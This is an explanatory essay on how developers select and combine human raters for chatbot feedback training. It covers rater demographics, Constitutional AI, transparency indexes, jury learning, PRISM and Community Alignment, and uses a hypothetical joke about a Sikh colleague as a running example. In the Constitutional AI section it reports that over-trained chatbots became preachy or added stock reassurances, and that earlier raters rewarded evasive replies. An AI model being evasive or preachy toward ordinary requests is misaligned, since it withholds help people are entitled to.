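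Selected pools of raters can also be narrow in language and country. Over 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and its contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Translation may lose an insult even when it preserves the sentence's meaning. Anthropic's reliance on American workers may have improved the writing, but an American can easily miss a slur that would be obvious to someone in Nairobi.

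Wider coverage is expensive. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. At a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate for 2026, those would cost $1.4 million, and having three people judge every pair instead of one would add $2.8 million. Paying for quality can also slow the work. Anthropic found it easier to encourage very good conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

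### Replacing the pool with written principles

AI feedback is the extreme case of rater selection, because a single language model replaces the whole human pool. Anthropic used AI feedback for judgements of harm in *Constitutional AI* (2022), but kept human judgements of helpfulness.

The researchers started with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The chatbot wrote a reply, criticised it using a written principle, and then revised it. They trained a new model on the revised replies. That model produced two replies to each prompt, and a language model judged which was better by one of 16 principles picked at random. Under one principle, the judging model was to choose the more harmless and ethical reply and reject toxic, racist or sexist ones.

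If the judging model gave the first reply a 70% probability of being better, the researchers used 0.7 as the label instead of recording a simple win. They trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbots less harmful than similarly helpful earlier ones that had learned from human judgements of harm. The new chatbots were also less evasive and tended to explain their objections to a request. Those trained for too long became preachy or added stock reassurances.

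However, the comparison doesn't show that an AI judge is better than a human one. The earlier raters had often rewarded evasive replies, but this time the researchers told the crowdworkers evaluating the chatbots to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were harmless. The improvement may therefore have come from clearer instructions, as it did with Sparrow's rules. A fairer test would give human raters the same 16 principles and train a second model on their choices. The crowdworkers also judged harm as a whole, so their verdict doesn't show whether the chatbots had become less prejudiced against any particular group.

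Written principles move part of the judgement from raters to whoever writes the principles. Anthropic's researchers chose their 16 informally, for research, though the company later experimented with asking the public for principles. The rest of the judgement is left to the model that applies the principles. A principle against racism doesn't settle whether a joke about someone's accent is racist, so the model's output depends on what it learned from internet text and any earlier human feedback.

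The judging model doesn't get tired or enjoy mocking a stammer. But if it misses one kind of insult, it may miss it in every comparison where that insult appears, while someone in a group of 40 people might have noticed it.

### What developers disclose about raters now

Companies have become more open about their principles than about the people who apply them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long new constitution for its chatbot, Claude, much of which explains the company's reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible replies. In 2024 OpenAI published the Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, and said it intended to use the document as guidance for the people who rate replies. Outsiders can therefore read what the judges are supposed to reward, but they can't tell from these documents how many of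 the judges are people or who those people are.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, don't supply the missing details about raters. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic explains that workers from outside platforms choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It also says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. The passage doesn't give the number of workers, their nationalities or the tests they took. OpenAI's 2022 survey covered only 19 contractors, but it did describe the raters.

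Stanford researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index measures this secrecy by scoring companies on what they disclose. In the first edition, published in 2023, ten developers met an average of 17% of the criteria on data labour, which cover matters such as where workers live, what they earn and what instructions they receive. The average score across all subjects reached 58 out of 100 in 2024 but fell to about 40 in December 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of that fall.

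Developers also buy judgements from specialist firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which can supply doctors, lawyers and programmers. The business is large enough that Meta agreed in 2025 to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Experts are useful when two replies give different doses of a drug. But a medical degree is weak evidence of how someone would judge a joke about disabled people, and a pool of professionals will contain few people who left school at 16. The supplier may also do the screening, so the developer may not know exactly what raters had to do to qualify.

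A developer could still test its suppliers' raters by sending two suppliers the same 1,000 pairs of replies, one insulting and one civil in each pair, and counting how often the raters prefer the insult. If one supplier's raters did so 5% of the time and the other's 8%, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. At a dollar per judgement, the test would cost $2,000.

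## Who should be chosen to judge, and on what grounds

Before a developer can count how often a supplier's raters prefer insults, somebody has to decide which replies are insulting. The raters and the developer may disagree about a joke, for example. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whose view should prevail depends on why the developer consulted the raters. They may be extending the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They may be supplying evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

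### One joke, judged for different reasons

In a hypothetical country where 2% of people are Sikhs, someone asks a chatbot for a joke to tell at an office party, and it writes one about a Sikh colleague's turban. Every Sikh finds the joke demeaning, and so do 40% of everyone else, so about 41% of people object. The chatbot company's policy allows jokes about religion as long as they don't express hatred, and its managers think this one is fine. The table applies Coyne's account to the joke.

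| What the raters are for | Whom to admit | What to ask them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the company's judgement | People who judge as the company would | Does this joke fit company policy? | Take the majority view and treat disagreement as error |
| Evidence of harm | People with relevant knowledge, including a good number of Sikhs | Given what you know, does this joke demean Sikhs? | Usually take the majority view |
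| Evidence of the community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would people here find this joke offensive? | Record what share object |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke? | Use a fair rule, such as majority vote |

Raters chosen to apply the company's judgement would approve the joke. A Sikh rater who kept objecting to such jokes would look unreliable, and the company would have grounds to remove them. Raters chosen for their knowledge of the harm would probably reject the joke. If the company surveyed a representative sample, it would learn that 41% of people object. If it gave a representative group the power to decide, the group would allow the joke by 59 votes to 41. The chatbot's behaviour can therefore change without anyone changing their mind about the joke.

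The number of Sikh raters the company needs depends on why it includes them. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular position often notice harms that outsiders miss. To learn about harm, the company needs enough Sikhs to hear where they disagree with one another, but to learn about the country's standards, it needs only two in every hundred raters.

Authority is the hardest of these roles to justify. Coyne accepts that taking the job doesn't give a single rater authority over anyone. But some philosophers argue that we should choose legislators by lot, and Coyne suggests that a randomly chosen group of raters could have a similar standing, provided the developer agrees to respect its decisions. The group has no authority if the developer overrules any decision it dislikes.

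For offensiveness, Coyne recommends treating raters as evidence of the community's standards and recording how divided they are. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, preserving disagreement in this way reduced toxicity more than majority voting did. The approach suits Coyne's own example, whether a chatbot should reproduce offensive words from popular songs, but it suits the turban joke less well because Sikhs supply only two of the 41 percentage points of objection. In a country where most people despised Sikhs, a chatbot trained on an accurate survey would learn to produce contemptuous replies about them. When a reply may demean a particular group, evidence from members of that group about the harm it does them seems a better guide than the general standard.

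Developers often mix these purposes. Coyne classes InstructGPT's raters as extensions of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Yet OpenAI also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which makes sense only if applicants might know something the researchers didn't. It told raters to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but didn't specify whose standard to use. Two conscientious raters could therefore judge the turban joke differently if one thought of company policy and the other of their Sikh neighbours. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters agree so little.

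Authority and evidence can support each other as grounds for choosing judges. We accept a jury's verdict partly because the court chose its members at random and partly because juries tend to reach the right answer. But Coyne considers it inconsistent to claim that raters represent the public while selecting them for agreement with the developer. A company that did this could appear to share responsibility for a cruel reply with the public while keeping nearly all the control.

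Coyne proposes separating the qualities that raters judge, and using different people, questions and ways of combining answers for each. The company could set the chatbot's tone itself, ask pharmacists about doses, and ask a representative group how to handle political controversies. Somebody would still have to decide how much a joke's wit counts against the hurt it causes, and Coyne notes that this again raises the question of who should judge.

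### The argument over choosing raters by character

If a reply's harm is partly a matter of fact, some people will be better at judging it than others. Few of us would let a random sample of the public decide the dose of a drug. Someone who dislikes Sikhs may be just as poor a judge of whether a joke would hurt Sikhs. Sap and colleagues found that attitudes of this kind predict how people rate racist posts. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should often choose "the most relevant, qualified people" instead of learning from whoever happened to label a dataset.

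Raters should be chosen for character as well as competence, because someone who knows that a joke demeans Sikhs may still enjoy it, and isn't harmed by it. Courts likewise keep a defendant's enemy off the jury, even if that person understands the evidence well.

Whoever writes the test decides what counts as kind. If it asked whether it is kinder to tell a friend that their novel is dull or to praise its better chapters, it would select people who shared its author's temperament. The developer could reduce this problem by testing only for contempt, using examples that people from many backgrounds recognise as contemptuous. It could also rely on rules that it didn't write. In their 2023 review, Kirk and colleagues suggest drawing on human rights law and staying close to existing legal systems, because they think it dangerous for small independent groups to make moral judgements that affect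 a whole society. Somebody must still turn the law into test questions, but outsiders can at least check those questions against a public standard.

A test may also exclude the people whom others insult most often. A member of such a group may fail for noticing an insult that the developer missed, like the dialect speaker in the Meta example, or for joking about the group in ways that shock the developer. Coyne warns that developers who remove unusual raters can mistake a minority's views for noise. The developer could let members of the group write the questions about it and set the answers. It should also compare pass rates between groups. If 60% of Sikh applicants pass and the pool needs ten Sikhs, the developer should test about 17 and find out why the others failed.

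Legitimacy is harder to establish, because nobody elected the raters and the people whom the chatbot insults can't vote them out. Defenders of selection can answer that an open crowd is also selected, by who turns up. The OpenAssistant volunteers who ranked replies were 89% men, though no one decided they should be. In most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and in one project five people supplied half of the feedback. Only nine of 50 papers described their workforce well. Without deliberate selection, then, raters are usually selected by accident, and nobody has to justify the result.

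This answer shows that open crowds have the same weakness, but it doesn't make the selected pool legitimate. It would be more promising to draw raters at random and exclude only those who fail a published test written by an independent body. Outsiders could then challenge the exclusions. Gordon and colleagues point to a similar protection in American courts, where a party can object if a juror is removed on impermissible grounds.

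Legitimacy also matters more for some decisions than for others. A fair vote seems a reasonable way to settle how a chatbot should discuss immigration policy. It is much less clear that a majority is entitled to decide for Sikhs that mocking them does no harm. Excluding people who enjoy the mockery seems easier to justify there than counting their votes equally.

### Stating the mix of raters

Gordon and colleagues designed a system that requires a developer to state whose judgements should count. They applied it to a toxicity classifier for online comments. The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic at all.

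Their system learns to predict how each of these people would rate a comment that they haven't seen. The developer describes who should fill the 12 jury seats, perhaps asking for four Black women and two conservatives. The system then finds people who fit and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 different juries and takes the median of those averages. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

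Two jurors can decide the outcome. If non-Sikhs would rate the turban joke 0.8 on average and Sikhs would rate it 3, a jury with no Sikhs scores it 0.8 and lets it through. One Sikh juror raises the score to 0.98, which isn't enough to block the joke, but two raise it to 1.17, which is. The developer couldn't fill those seats from this dataset, because it recorded whether religion was important to people but not which religion they followed.

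The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries and analysed 16 of their choices. These juries gave non-white people 2.9 times as much representation as the original data did, and non-binary people 31.5 times as much. On average, 13.6% of decisions differed from those of an ordinary classifier. Pairs of raters disagreed on 46% of the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37% of the rest.

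These figures show that the choice of jury can matter, but they probably overstate its effect, because the jury system also predicts ratings differently from the ordinary classifier. Some decisions might have changed even with the original mix of people, and the changed decisions are not necessarily better.

The ordinary classifier's predictions of an individual's ratings were wrong by an average of 0.90 points. Information about the person's demographic and political groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for only about a third of the improvement, which supports choosing raters by testing applicants' judgements instead of relying on their race or party.

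Coyne treats jury learning as an example of authority, because the developer decides whose votes count without claiming that the jurors' answer is correct. But a jury whose mix the developer chooses is not a random sample of the public, so it doesn't clearly meet Coyne's own condition for authority. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that companies may use a jury's verdict to avoid responsibility. Their experiment measured changes in a classifier's decisions and didn't train a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether such juries make chatbots less cruel.

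### Recruiting across countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to widen the pool of raters without deciding in advance who judges well. The 1,500 participants completed a survey about themselves and then held 8,011 conversations with language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. They encouraged people to discuss their values and subjects that were controversial where they lived, and linked every score to the person's profile.

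Those links let the team simulate different pools of raters. The team drew groups from the American and British samples, let each group choose its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 representative people. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population as a whole at least as well as the representative groups' choices did, but left non-white people worse off, which average satisfaction alone would not have shown.

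Even the most popular model left many people dissatisfied. Americans shown its answer beside those of three other models would prefer it only 45% of the time, compared with 25% if people liked all four equally.

Kirk and colleagues ask whether there should be limits on what counts as "legitimate" feedback, since a person's preferences may conflict with their own interests or other people's. PRISM doesn't use a test of character to set such a limit. Its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample still skews white, Western and educated. The simulations measured people's satisfaction with existing models. The team reported that only 0.06% of the dataset was toxic, but that figure describes the conversations, not the behaviour of a model trained on them.

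### Giving raters a real choice

Even carefully selected raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to comfort the user through their faith, while others would prefer secular advice. If all the replies are secular, the data can't record a preference for a religious one.

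To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies so that one expressed a value, one its opposite and one a balance between them. The pairs of values included religious tradition versus secular reasoning, and personal freedom versus economic and physical security.

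Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose replies leaned strongly towards secular reasoning and personal freedom. Their English replies matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four separate replies to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average. Asking a single model to write four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

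Training on ordinary replies, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, barely moved a model towards the values the researchers had chosen. After training on deliberately varied replies, models beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so this shows that a model could learn the values but not whether people liked it better afterwards.

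Selecting raters for kindness may not help if every reply they compare is cruel. If all four replies mock a colleague's turban, even the kindest raters can only pick the mildest, as Anthropic's crowdworkers often seem to have done. The developer therefore has to make sure that at least one of the replies is kind.

Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The team paid participants by the hour, trained them and checked that they were paying attention. Half of the participants contributed at least 26 conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Participants explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. Researchers could use these records to find people who repeatedly prefer demeaning replies and read any reasons they gave.

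The study measured whose values models represent and how easily training can change them, but it didn't test whether a model trained on the dataset treats people less cruelly. Greater variety could even make choosing raters more important. A method that helps a model learn neglected religious values might also help it learn contempt, if some replies expressed contempt and enough raters chose those replies.

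### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also consult people before anyone judges a reply, by asking them for the written principles a language model applies in Constitutional AI. Anthropic gathered principles from the public with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, and OpenAI sought public input on its own principles in 2025. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, the version in which an outside body chooses the principles, as a likely mixture of authority and evidence. The body has authority because it is representative, and the model's understanding of a word such as "demeaning" draws on evidence in the text it learned from.

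People may agree to kinder rules for a chatbot than their choices between replies would suggest. Someone who would laugh at the turban joke might still agree that a chatbot shouldn't mock people for their religion, especially if they are religious themselves. PRISM gives some reason to expect a difference between rules and choices. Its participants' stated priorities for a chatbot were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. The subjects people discussed or the design of the task could also explain the weak relationship.

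However, the model that applies the rule might decide that the joke mocks a turban and not a religion, and allow it. To test whether public principles reduce cruelty, researchers have to compare models that differ only in whose principles they were trained on. Counting the public suggestions a company adopted would only measure how responsive it was to the public.
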